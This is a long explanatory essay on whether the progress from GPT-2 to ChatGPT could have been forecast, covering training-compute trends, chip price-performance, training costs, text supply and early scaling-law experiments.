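# How predictable was the jump from GPT-2 to ChatGPT?

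## The models from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and what there was to predict

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the artificial intelligence company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Users type a question or request in ordinary language and get back an answer, an essay or computer code. OpenAI built it on a series of language models called GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer". A transformer is the type of neural network that nearly all such models use. In February 2019 the newest model in the series was GPT-2, which could continue a piece of writing plausibly for about a page but was not much use for anything else.

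People have argued since then about whether anyone could have foreseen the change. They often mean different things by "the change", because it covers several developments over those 45 months, some much easier to foresee than others. Forecasting how many computer chips a company will buy, for example, is different from forecasting whether the public will want a chatbot.

### How a language model works

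A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words; GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

To generate text, a program picks one of the likelier next tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

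The model calculates these probabilities using its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, runs the model over real text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability it gives to each token that actually came next. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text. It is the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave the right token, so a lower loss is better. If the model gave the right token a probability of one quarter, the loss on that token is 1.39; at one half it is 0.69. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens.

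Nobody has to write out correct answers for pre-training, since the text already contains them. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues pointed out that web pages are also full of incidental examples of tasks. For instance, an article that quotes a French politician and then gives the English contains an example of translation, so a model that gets better at predicting such articles should also get a little better at translating.

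Developers can change how a model behaves after pre-training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For instance, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate reviews with a given star rating. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model towards answers that people rate highly. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a handful of worked examples into the input and the model continues the pattern, with no change to its parameters. Radford and colleagues did this with GPT-2, giving it pairs of English and French sentences before the one they wanted translated, but the technique became famous only with GPT-3.

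### The models and their numbers

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication). Training a model of this type takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The forecasting essay *GPT-4 Predictions* gives the usual figure of 3.14 × 10²³.

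GPT-2's training compute is harder to estimate. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gave the number of parameters (1.5 billion) and the amount of training text (40 gigabytes from 8 million web pages), but not the training compute. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) converted the 40 gigabytes into roughly 10 billion tokens, at four bytes per token. One pass through that text would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but OpenAI never published how many passes it made. Thomas, who was training his own copies of the model, had to guess.

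There are two ways to estimate GPT-2's training compute. *GPT-4 Predictions* puts GPT-3 at about 200 times the training compute of GPT-2, which implies 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, or about 17 passes through the text. The other estimate is based on the hardware. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, gave a figure of 32 Google TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours, at a cost of about $43,000, in a note that Willison (2026) reposted. Each chip can do at most 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At full speed, the total would be 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and at a more realistic 30% of full speed it would be 7 × 10²⁰. So 1.6 × 10²¹ is probably right to within a factor of two or three, which is precise enough here because the models that followed were larger by far more than that.

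Outsiders routinely estimate training compute from indirect evidence. Papers often do not report it in a straightforward way, according to *Estimation*, the guide to the research institute Epoch AI's public database of AI models. The least certain compute estimate in the series is for GPT-3.5, the model underneath ChatGPT. In *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI puts it at 2.578 × 10²⁴ FLOP and marks the figure "Speculative". The model may have 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. Microsoft researchers published that parameter count, then reportedly retracted the paper because they did not know the true count.

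| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 1.5 billion (disclosed) | 40 GB (disclosed); about 10 billion tokens (outside estimate) | about 1.6 × 10²¹ (outside estimate) |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion (disclosed) | 300 billion tokens (disclosed) | 3.14 × 10²³ (follows from the disclosed figures) |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | up to 175 billion (disclosed) | GPT-3's, plus example answers and human rankings (disclosed) | GPT-3's, plus the fine-tuning |
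| GPT-3.5 | during 2022 | perhaps 175 billion (unconfirmed) | not disclosed | about 2.6 × 10²⁴ (outside estimate, speculative) |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | not disclosed | GPT-3.5's, plus fine-tuning for conversation (amount not disclosed) | no separate figure |

On these numbers, training compute rose about 200-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and then perhaps eightfold to GPT-3.5, or roughly 1,600-fold overall. The second estimate is much less reliable than the first. Developers stopped disclosing the numbers when the models became pleasant to use, so any argument about whether scale explains ChatGPT relies on a guess about the last model's compute.

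### Summarizing a news story

Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on summarization by giving it news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail* with "TL;DR:" added at the end, the internet shorthand ("too long; didn't read") that people put before a summary. They let the model write 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences. They scored the result with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote.

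GPT-2 averaged 21.4, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the story. Copying the first three sentences scored 31.6, and the best purpose-built system of the time scored 32.8. GPT-2's output looked like a summary, but it focused on the end of the article and muddled details, such as how many cars were in a crash. The researchers judged the model's performance without task-specific training "still far from use-able" for practical purposes.

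From ChatGPT's first day, a user could paste in a story, ask for a three-sentence summary, and get one that covered the main point, though it sometimes got facts wrong. Comparing everyday use with a 2019 benchmark score can't show exactly how large the gain was, but the improvement was obvious without ROUGE. Part of it came from ChatGPT's ability to take in more text at once. *GPT-4 Predictions* lists a limit of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2, which a longish article fills, and 4,096 for ChatGPT.

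One hopeful sign in the 2019 result was that GPT-2's score fell by 6.4 points when the researchers left out the "TL;DR:". The prompt had moved the model towards summarizing, though nobody had trained it to summarize. A reader in February 2019 could reasonably have seen this as the start of something big, or as a curiosity, since the model still scored worse than copying and pasting text.

### Five different predictions

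The easiest forecast for that reader to make was that the inputs (computing power, money and text) would grow. This forecast is about budgets and factories, so it requires no opinion on what the models will do. Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected the training compute of 123 milestone systems and called its growth "astonishingly regular over time".

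A slightly bolder forecaster could have said that prediction error would fall as the inputs grew. GPT-2 came in four sizes, so its launch paper already included a small test of this. Perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles dropped from 37.5 for the smallest model to 17.5 for the largest, and Radford and colleagues reported that all four models were still improving with more training time. Researchers later fitted such results to formulas called scaling laws. *GPT-4 Predictions* used one of them to calculate a loss of 2.58 for GPT-2 and 2.00 for GPT-3. These losses are calculated rather than measured, but the change between them looks modest, like going from thirteen equally likely next tokens to between seven and eight.

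Particular abilities are harder to predict than loss. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, gave the example of three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, though loss fell smoothly across the whole range. Ganguli and colleagues explained that any one task is a tiny part of what a model can output, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average hardly moves, much as the weather on a given day is harder to forecast than the seasonal average. In *A few technical points to keep in mind*, a set of slides from 2023, Bowman said that the trends are reliable enough to attract money, but that nobody can use them to predict which abilities the next model will have.

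That is not true of every ability. Ganguli and colleagues themselves found that, on average across many tasks, lower loss goes with better performance, and in the GPT-2 paper several abilities improved fairly steadily with size. On a set of factual questions, the largest model got 4.1% right, about five times as many as the smallest. (Alec Radford, the paper's first author, tried 100 of the questions and got 14 right, or 17 by a more generous count.) Extending that trend would have correctly predicted better answers from bigger models. But small models scored near zero on three-digit addition, so there was no trend to extend.

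A model can have an ability and still not be a usable assistant. OpenAI reported in 2019 that it took "a few tries" to get a good sample out of GPT-2, and that even on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, only about half the samples were reasonable. A researcher can throw away the bad samples, but someone asking for help with a letter wants the first reply to be decent and to do what they asked. A model that has only learned to continue text may answer a question with more questions. To predict a usable assistant, a forecaster therefore had to predict that somebody would find a way to make the models do as people asked, and that it would work well enough to sell or give away. OpenAI's way of doing this involved RLHF.

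The last thing to predict was that huge numbers of people would start using ChatGPT around the end of 2022. Technical evidence was almost no help here, because adoption depended on price, the design of a web page and a company's decision to launch. In February 2019, OpenAI was refusing to release the full GPT-2 for fear of spam and fake news, so a forecaster who expected far stronger models could sensibly have expected OpenAI to withhold them too. Even InstructGPT, which followed instructions quite well, had been out for ten months before ChatGPT, and most people had not heard of it.

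Each of these targets depended on the ones before it. A mass-market assistant required the abilities, which required lower loss, which required the inputs, and each stage could have failed even if the earlier ones had succeeded. If a forecaster in 2019 had given each step a 70% chance, assuming the previous steps had worked out, the chance of all five would have been about 17%. At 90% each, it would have been 59%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how someone could have firmly believed in bigger and better models and still, without contradiction, been surprised by ChatGPT.

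### What "predictable" means, and as of when

An outcome counts as predictable here if a reasonable person using what was public at a given date would have given it a substantial probability, which can be less than half. A one-in-four chance of ChatGPT would have been a good forecast, and one in a thousand a bad one. The reasonable person reads the published papers and can do the arithmetic, but has no access to a laboratory's private results. Whether anyone made the forecast doesn't matter, because predictable things often go unpredicted when nobody thinks about them, and occasionally someone correctly predicts something that no reasonable reading of the evidence supported.

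The outcome has to be specific too. "Language models will get better" was a safe prediction in 2019, and it would have come true even if the models had stayed a research tool until 2030.

How predictable something was also depends on the information date, which is when the forecaster stops reading. Three dates are useful. In February 2019, 45 months before ChatGPT, the public had the GPT-2 paper, some samples hand-picked by OpenAI, and the smallest of the four models to try. OpenAI did not release the full-size model until that November, so most people judging GPT-2 at its launch had never used that version.

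By mid-2020, OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that could be prompted with a few examples of a task, and had begun to let selected developers use it. Almost two and a half years before ChatGPT's release, forecasters could therefore compare GPT-2 with a model trained on about 200 times as much compute and see how the results differed.

At the end of 2021, ChatGPT was eleven months away. Several other companies had built models on GPT-3's scale or larger, including DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. Google researchers had also fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 datasets rewritten as plain instructions, work that *Compute-intensive models* dates to September 2021. InstructGPT had not yet appeared. The end of 2021 is the last point at which predicting a usable assistant was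 a real forecast, because OpenAI offered something close to one from January 2022.

Dates like these help guard against hindsight, which even good sources can introduce. Sevilla and colleagues published their regular curve in February 2022, so nobody could have looked at it in 2019, although a diligent person could have drawn part of it from papers already published. The formula used to calculate the losses of GPT-2 and GPT-3 also dates from 2022. The fair test is whether someone at the time could have assembled the same evidence from what was available.

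In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI listed ways to use systems like GPT-2 to produce spam, along with four good uses it anticipated: writing assistants, "more capable dialogue agents", translation without example translations to learn from, and better speech recognition. In hindsight, the dialogue agents look like a prediction of ChatGPT, but OpenAI listed them as one use among four and gave no date or probability.

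The other trap is selective memory. People repeat the forecasts that came true and forget the ones that didn't, even when the same forecaster made both, sometimes in the same document. *GPT-4 Predictions*, from early 2023, is about the model after ChatGPT, but it shows how this happens. It correctly predicted that GPT-4 would set a record on a well-known exam-style benchmark. It also repeated a report that the model would handle only text, when in fact it could take in images, and its central estimate of the model's training compute was a little over a quarter of what Epoch AI later estimated. Quoting only the first forecast, or only the other two, would give a misleading picture of the method. A way of forecasting has to be judged on its whole record, and most of the people who now say they saw ChatGPT coming have no such record.

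## Trends in compute, chip prices, spending and text visible in 2019

Nine months before GPT-2 came out, OpenAI had already published a curve showing how fast training compute was growing. According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the largest training runs had doubled in compute every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold in all. The post compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that pace the rise would have been sevenfold. (The post's first version, which survives in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), gave Moore's law an 18-month doubling time and the rise as twelvefold.)

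A reader in February 2019 could therefore be confident that the inputs would grow, but not about how much. The forecasts for November 2022 that someone could reasonably draw from this history differ by a factor of almost seven million, depending on the doubling time and the starting model.

### How OpenAI counted

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who did the analysis, preferred to count operations directly. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, shows how this works. Processing one image takes 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, and each costs six operations in training, the same factor as for language models. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so its training compute was:

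0.75 × 10⁹ × 6 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

When a paper gave too little detail for this method, OpenAI estimated compute from the hardware. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. If the chips did useful work a third of the time, that comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, almost the same answer as the first method gave. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value. That is accurate enough to measure the trend, because a threefold error is less than two doublings and the trend covered eighteen.

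The post measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The highest point on the chart was AlphaGo Zero, a program released in October 2017 by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that taught itself the board game Go. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives its training compute as about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, compared with about 19 for GPT-2.

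The choice of systems is a bigger weakness than the counting. The trend rested on 15 systems, which Amodei and Hernandez chose because they were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail. Few dealt with language. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer appears only in an appendix of important results that needed little compute, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. Nothing in the chart suggested that the big budgets would go to text next.

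Amodei and Hernandez attributed the growth in compute partly to better chips, but mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and kept being willing to pay for them. Most projects from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs. By 2016, Google researchers were using 800 for a single experiment in automated network design.

They also warned that cost would eventually limit this growth. They believed the hardware behind the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world was spending a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so spending still had room to rise. They concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". This wording stops short of predicting that the trend would continue, and they added that past trends can't show how long the growth will last.

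In November 2019, OpenAI extended its data on training compute back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years up to 2012. The older estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten, but fifty years of slow growth made the fast growth after 2012 look brief. Readers in February 2019 didn't have this addition.

### The 2022 re-estimate

Sevilla and colleagues found a slower trend than OpenAI in their dataset of 123 systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* gives a doubling time of 5.7 months from 2010 to early 2022. For the period OpenAI had studied, it gives 3.7 months, which is close to OpenAI's figure. The uncertainty range for that estimate is 2.8 to 6.2 months, so it also includes 5.7.

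For the years after December 2017, they got a doubling time of 4.5 months. Compute grew faster in each of the two periods than over the whole decade because the trend drops between them. Their fitted line for the earlier period ends near 10²¹ FLOP, and the line for the later period starts near 5 × 10¹⁹. A few very large game-playing programs had probably pulled up the end of the first line, and nothing of that size followed for a while.

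Sevilla and colleagues preferred to treat the largest models as a separate group. On their account, companies with big budgets began training these models in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero. The group's training compute started two to three orders of magnitude above the rest and doubled only about every ten months. This fits what happened after 2017 better than a single trend line does. But Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match, the group has fewer than twenty members, and they said they were not confident in the distinction.

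The same history supports doubling times of 3.4 months, 5.7 months or about ten months, depending on which systems are included and when the trend line ends.

### Running the trend to November 2022

If compute starts at C₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

C = C₀ × 2^(t/d)

GPT-2 took about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and came out 45 months before ChatGPT. AlphaGo Zero took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP and came out 61 months before ChatGPT. The table projects training compute forward from each model using four doubling times. Only two of these, two years and 3.4 months, were in use in February 2019.

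| Doubling time | Starting from GPT-2 (FLOP) | Starting from AlphaGo Zero (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 9.3 × 10²³ |
| 9.9 months (large models, 2022 estimate) | 3.7 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5.7 months (2010 to 2022, 2022 estimate) | 3.8 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 3.4 months (OpenAI, 2018) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁸ |

The outside estimate of GPT-3.5's training compute is about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Extrapolated from GPT-2, OpenAI's rate overshoots this by a factor of six, and the 5.7-month rate undershoots it by a factor of seven. Moore's law, which reflects only ordinary hardware progress, undershoots it by a factor of more than 400.

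If we start from AlphaGo Zero, the ranking reverses. Moore's law gives the closest estimate, within a factor of three, and OpenAI's rate gives the worst, about 15,000 times too high. *Compute-intensive models* puts the training compute of xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's rate predicts almost 90 times that much for a model released more than two years earlier.

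AlphaGo Zero is a bad starting point for a compute forecast because it was an outlier even among expensive projects, and applying the average growth rate to it carries its excess into every later year. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master were the first models above 10²³ FLOP, with more than ten times the compute of any earlier model, and nobody published another of similar size until Google's chatbot Meena in 2020. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws a version of the trend line that reaches 20,000 petaflop/s-days at GPT-3's release in May 2020. Extending that line back to October 2017 gives about 36 petaflop/s-days, one-fiftieth of what DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero.

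Extrapolating from the trend line instead of the outlier reduces the overestimate, but the line still reaches about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by November 2022, some 300 times the estimate for GPT-3.5.

The extrapolation from GPT-2 comes closest, but partly by luck, because training compute didn't grow at a steady rate from GPT-2 to its successors. It doubled about every two months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, then about every ten months between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, if the estimate for GPT-3.5 is right. The average doubling time of 4.2 months happens to be close to the published rates.

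A better explanation is that OpenAI's language models were catching up in training compute with systems like AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. GPT-2 used about a hundredth of AlphaGo Zero's compute, and GPT-3 used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. A forecaster in February 2019 could see, without extrapolating a trend, that training a model with 100 times GPT-2's compute was technically possible, because DeepMind had done a training run that big sixteen months earlier.

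OpenAI was also using far more compute for games than for text. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI Five, its system for the video game *Dota 2*, took 6.7 × 10²² FLOP on 1,536 chips, or about 40 times GPT-2's compute. The paper on it appeared in December 2019, but the system had already played professionals in public in 2018. Facebook's language model RoBERTa came out in July 2019, five months after GPT-2, and used five times as much compute. The open question in early 2019 was whether anyone would give text prediction the kind of budget that games already had.

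### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Training compute can grow because each dollar buys more of it or because people spend more money on it. The growth in compute per dollar was fairly predictable, and researchers had been measuring it for years.

AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI, used data up to early 2017 in *Recent trend in the cost of computing* and found that the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled about every 3.7 years. Its *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) found three different rates, depending on the kind of arithmetic. For ordinary calculations, which store each number in 32 bits, prices had fallen at a rate that would make computing ten times cheaper in 17 years. For 16-bit calculations, which are often precise enough for neural networks, it would take ten years. On newer chips with special circuits that multiply and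 add 16-bit numbers in one step, it would take five.

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* used a larger set of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. This is close to the 2.5 years that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had assumed in her 2020 forecasting model. Epoch AI found no clear difference between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and argued that AI Impacts had based its fastest figure on too few chips.

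| Measurement | Doubling time of price-performance | Gain over 45 months |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 32-bit, 2011 to early 2020 | 5.1 years | 1.7-fold |
| AI Impacts, data to early 2017 | 3.7 years | 2.0-fold |
| AI Impacts, 16-bit, 2015 to early 2020 | 3.0 years | 2.4-fold |
| Epoch AI, all GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 2.5 years | 2.9-fold |
| Epoch AI, GPUs common in AI research | 2.1 years | 3.5-fold |
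| AI Impacts, 16-bit with special circuits | 1.5 years | 5.6-fold |

These figures span more than a factor of three, but the disagreement hardly matters here because compute rose roughly 1,600-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5. That is between ten and eleven doublings, of which cheaper chips supplied one and a half on Epoch AI's main figure. Chip performance per dollar has since improved faster, doubling every 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, but even that rate would have produced less than a fivefold gain over 45 months.

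Nearly all the rest of the increase in compute had to come from higher spending, apart from whatever engineers gained by keeping the chips busier. With chips delivering 2.9 times as much compute per dollar, spending on the final training run had to grow about 550-fold. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 by Karpathy's figure, which implies about $24 million for GPT-3.5. Using the fastest and slowest price series gives a range of $12 million to $41 million. The calculation is crude, but it roughly works for GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million according to an outside estimate that Sevilla and colleagues quote. GPT-3 therefore cost about 107 times as much as GPT-2 and used 200 times the compute.

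It might have been possible to extrapolate spending too, since later studies found a fairly regular trend. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covered 41 models that had ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. It counted the share of the chips' purchase price that each training run used up, plus the cost of electricity. On this measure, costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), covered 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 and found growth of about 3.2-fold a year.

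Over 45 months, these rates multiply spending by 27 and 75. GPT-2's cost of $43,000 would grow to $1.1 million or $3.2 million by November 2022. GPT-3 had already cost more than either amount by May 2020. Even a forecaster who had the later studies and started from GPT-2's cost would have guessed too low, because the studies track the most expensive projects and GPT-2 was not one of them.

The price of a single training run also understates what a laboratory has to commit. Cottier and colleagues estimated that, counting experiments and failed attempts, developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. Research staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of four models they studied closely, including GPT-3. They also estimated that GPT-4's training run cost $40 million, while the hardware it ran on cost $800 million to buy.

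Cost still constrained OpenAI's research in 2020. Its researchers tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but discovered after training that a bug had left some in. They reported that retraining was too expensive to be feasible. The model cost $5 million, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before. A forecaster could use chip-price trends to estimate how much computing power $5 million would buy in 2020, but not to predict whether OpenAI would spend that much on a model or spend it again to retrain one.

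### How much text there was

No one had charted the growth of training text as OpenAI had charted compute. Amodei and Hernandez set data aside because it was hard to track, and Sevilla and colleagues left it for later work. But a forecaster mostly needed to know whether the supply of text would run out, and the GPT-2 paper was a good source on that.

Radford and colleagues built GPT-2's training set, WebText, from pages linked on the discussion site Reddit. They kept only links with at least three "karma", the site's measure of user approval, as an easy way to select pages that people thought were worth reading. They also removed duplicates and Wikipedia articles.

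OpenAI chose to limit GPT-2's training text to 40 gigabytes. The GPT-2 paper describes Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, as many orders of magnitude larger than the datasets then used for language models. A single monthly crawl contained more than two billion pages. But much of the archive is menus, spam and gibberish, and earlier researchers had found many of the documents close to unintelligible.

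In February 2019 there was clearly enough text, but it was less clear that anyone could clean it well enough. Evidence that they could came within months. Facebook's RoBERTa used 160 gigabytes of text in July 2019, and in October Google researchers released a cleaned dataset of about 750 gigabytes from one month of Common Crawl. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. It selected the better pages with a program trained to recognize text resembling WebText and other trusted sources. By mid-2020 a forecaster could see that the supply of usable text would not limit the next few models.

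Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, the amount of text processed in training grew much less than the datasets did. GPT-2 made about 17 passes through WebText, processing something like 170 billion tokens in all. Thomas notes that repeating the data was normal then because large collections were hard to get. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens, less than twice as many, although far fewer of them were repeats. Of the 200-fold increase in compute between the two models, a factor of about 117 came from the larger number of parameters and less than two from the additional tokens, so dataset growth would have been a poor basis for predicting GPT-3.

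### The case that growth would disappoint

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, an essay revised on 9 February 2019, five days before GPT-2's release, Ben Garfinkel drew the opposite conclusion from those who took OpenAI's chart as a sign of rapid progress. He argued that before people saw the chart, they already knew how much AI had improved since 2012, and they thought compute had been growing at an ordinary pace. If compute had really been growing much faster, the same improvement had taken far more compute than they thought, so each doubling must have produced less improvement.

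A sevenfold increase is just under three doublings, and a 300,000-fold increase is about eighteen. Someone who had credited all the progress to three doublings, and then learned that there had been eighteen, should cut their estimate of the progress per doubling to about a sixth. Garfinkel added that faster growth is also harder to sustain. Together, these points suggest that progress will slow fairly soon and that AI will be less advanced by then than people hoped.

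He thought this should be the default reading. In other fields, people usually treat fast-growing inputs as bad news. Drug companies, for instance, worry that their research budgets have grown exponentially while they still produce new drugs at about the same rate. He thought anyone who treated AI differently needed an argument, such as evidence that some threshold of computing power would unlock much more capable systems. The reasoning persuaded some people. The forum post *On AI and Compute* describes how its writer first expected huge advances from the faster doubling time, then found that others had concluded the opposite.

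Ryan Carey had made the point about cost in more detail in July 2018. He put AlphaGo Zero's cost at about $10 million and noted that the compute used in the largest runs was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute took four to twelve years to fall tenfold. The cost of the largest run would therefore grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Amazon and Google each had research budgets of around $20 billion, and if one of them spent it all on a single run, the trend could last about 3.5 to 4.5 years. If the US government spent 1% of GDP, as it had on the Manhattan Project, the trend could last five or six years. Carey thought it might last up to ten if much cheaper hardware came along. He contrasted his estimates with that of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had told a committee of the US Congress that he expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing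 hardware.

Carey and Garfinkel were right that the trend would end. It ended sooner than Carey's limits required, and Brockman's forecast failed almost as soon as he made it. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling in the compute used for the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. Continuing the trend would have taken a model with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, costing between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

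(Lohn and Musser saw the same years differently and wrote that the trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. GPT-3 was five or six times below their line, which at that growth rate is a delay of only eight months. Lyzhov was measuring from the outlier, AlphaGo Zero, and so found a sudden stop.)

But running out of money was not what stopped the growth. GPT-4's training run, the most expensive that Cottier and colleagues found up to the end of 2023, cost about a five-hundredth of Carey's $20 billion. Sevilla and colleagues suggested several other causes, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when some GPUs sold for up to three times their list price, and the difficulty of splitting one model across thousands of chips. Carey had presented his figures as upper limits, and they held, but they are not much use for predicting what a company will do, because companies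 usually spend far less than they could.

Garfinkel's conclusion about progress proved less accurate than his point about sustainability. Language models improved dramatically in the same years that the record for training compute barely moved. Much of the explanation is in his final footnote, where he says that OpenAI's data describe only the best-funded projects and may imply little about others. Language models were not among the best-funded projects in 2019, so their training compute could grow a hundredfold before it reached the level where growth had stalled.

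His claim about diminishing returns is harder to judge. It may be correct in the sense that each doubling of compute achieved less than people had once believed, and the modest fall in loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would fit with that. But compute data can't settle it, because the chart shows only how much compute was used. To predict what another hundredfold increase would do for a language model, people had to look at how language models' performance changed with scale.

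In January 2022, Lohn and Musser made the cost argument again, more forcefully. They calculated that staying on the old trend would have required training a model with just over a million petaflop/s-days of compute by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. If the trend continued, a single training run would cost more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Halving chip prices every two years would delay that only until May 2027. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. They advised policymakers to plan for progress that relied more on better algorithms and hardware, and on specialized applications, than on ever larger training runs.

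They were right that compute would fall below the old trend, but wrong about the strategy. In March 2023, fourteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That was about one-eightieth of what the old trend predicted, but still 67 times as much as GPT-3. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about seven times in 65 months, or once every nine months. This is much slower than the growth in OpenAI's chart, much faster than Moore's law, and close to the ten-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues had found for large models.

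ChatGPT needed even less than that. It came two and a half years after GPT-3 and used perhaps eight times as much compute. At the end of 2021, a forecaster could have accepted the whole cost argument and expected the old trend to collapse, but still expected OpenAI to have enough compute for ChatGPT.

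## Scaling experiments on prediction error

More compute was useful only if bigger models were also better. Researchers can measure one kind of improvement precisely, which is a drop in the model's prediction error, or loss. By February 2019 they had found that loss fell along a smooth curve as training text increased, and by January 2020 they had found similar curves for model size and compute. These curves predicted GPT-3's loss well, although GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than any model in the experiments that produced them.

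### Baidu's measurements in 2017

The first broad study came from the Chinese technology company Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition on samples of very different sizes. Their word-predicting models saw between 0.1% and 40% of a standard dataset of about a billion words, a 400-fold range. At each step the researchers searched for the model size that worked best. The loss fitted this formula:

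L = a × m^(−0.066)

Here m is the number of training words and a is a constant that depends on the task and the type of network. This kind of formula is called a power law, and its exponent here is −0.066. Doubling m from any starting value multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.066), or about 0.955, which is a 4.5% reduction. Ten times as much text lowers the loss by 14%.

Hestness and colleagues got almost exactly the same exponent from two quite different network designs. A better design lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. This helps forecasters because it suggests that the trend can continue without any particular invention. But neither design was a transformer, and the word models used only the 10,000 most common words.

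The close fit to the curve may also partly reflect how the models were tuned. From about 10% of the dataset onward, the word models did worse than the formula predicted. The researchers took this as a sign that their training settings were wrong, and after more tuning the results came back to the curve or just above it. They may well have been right, but doing extra tuning whenever results miss the curve tends to bring them closer to it.

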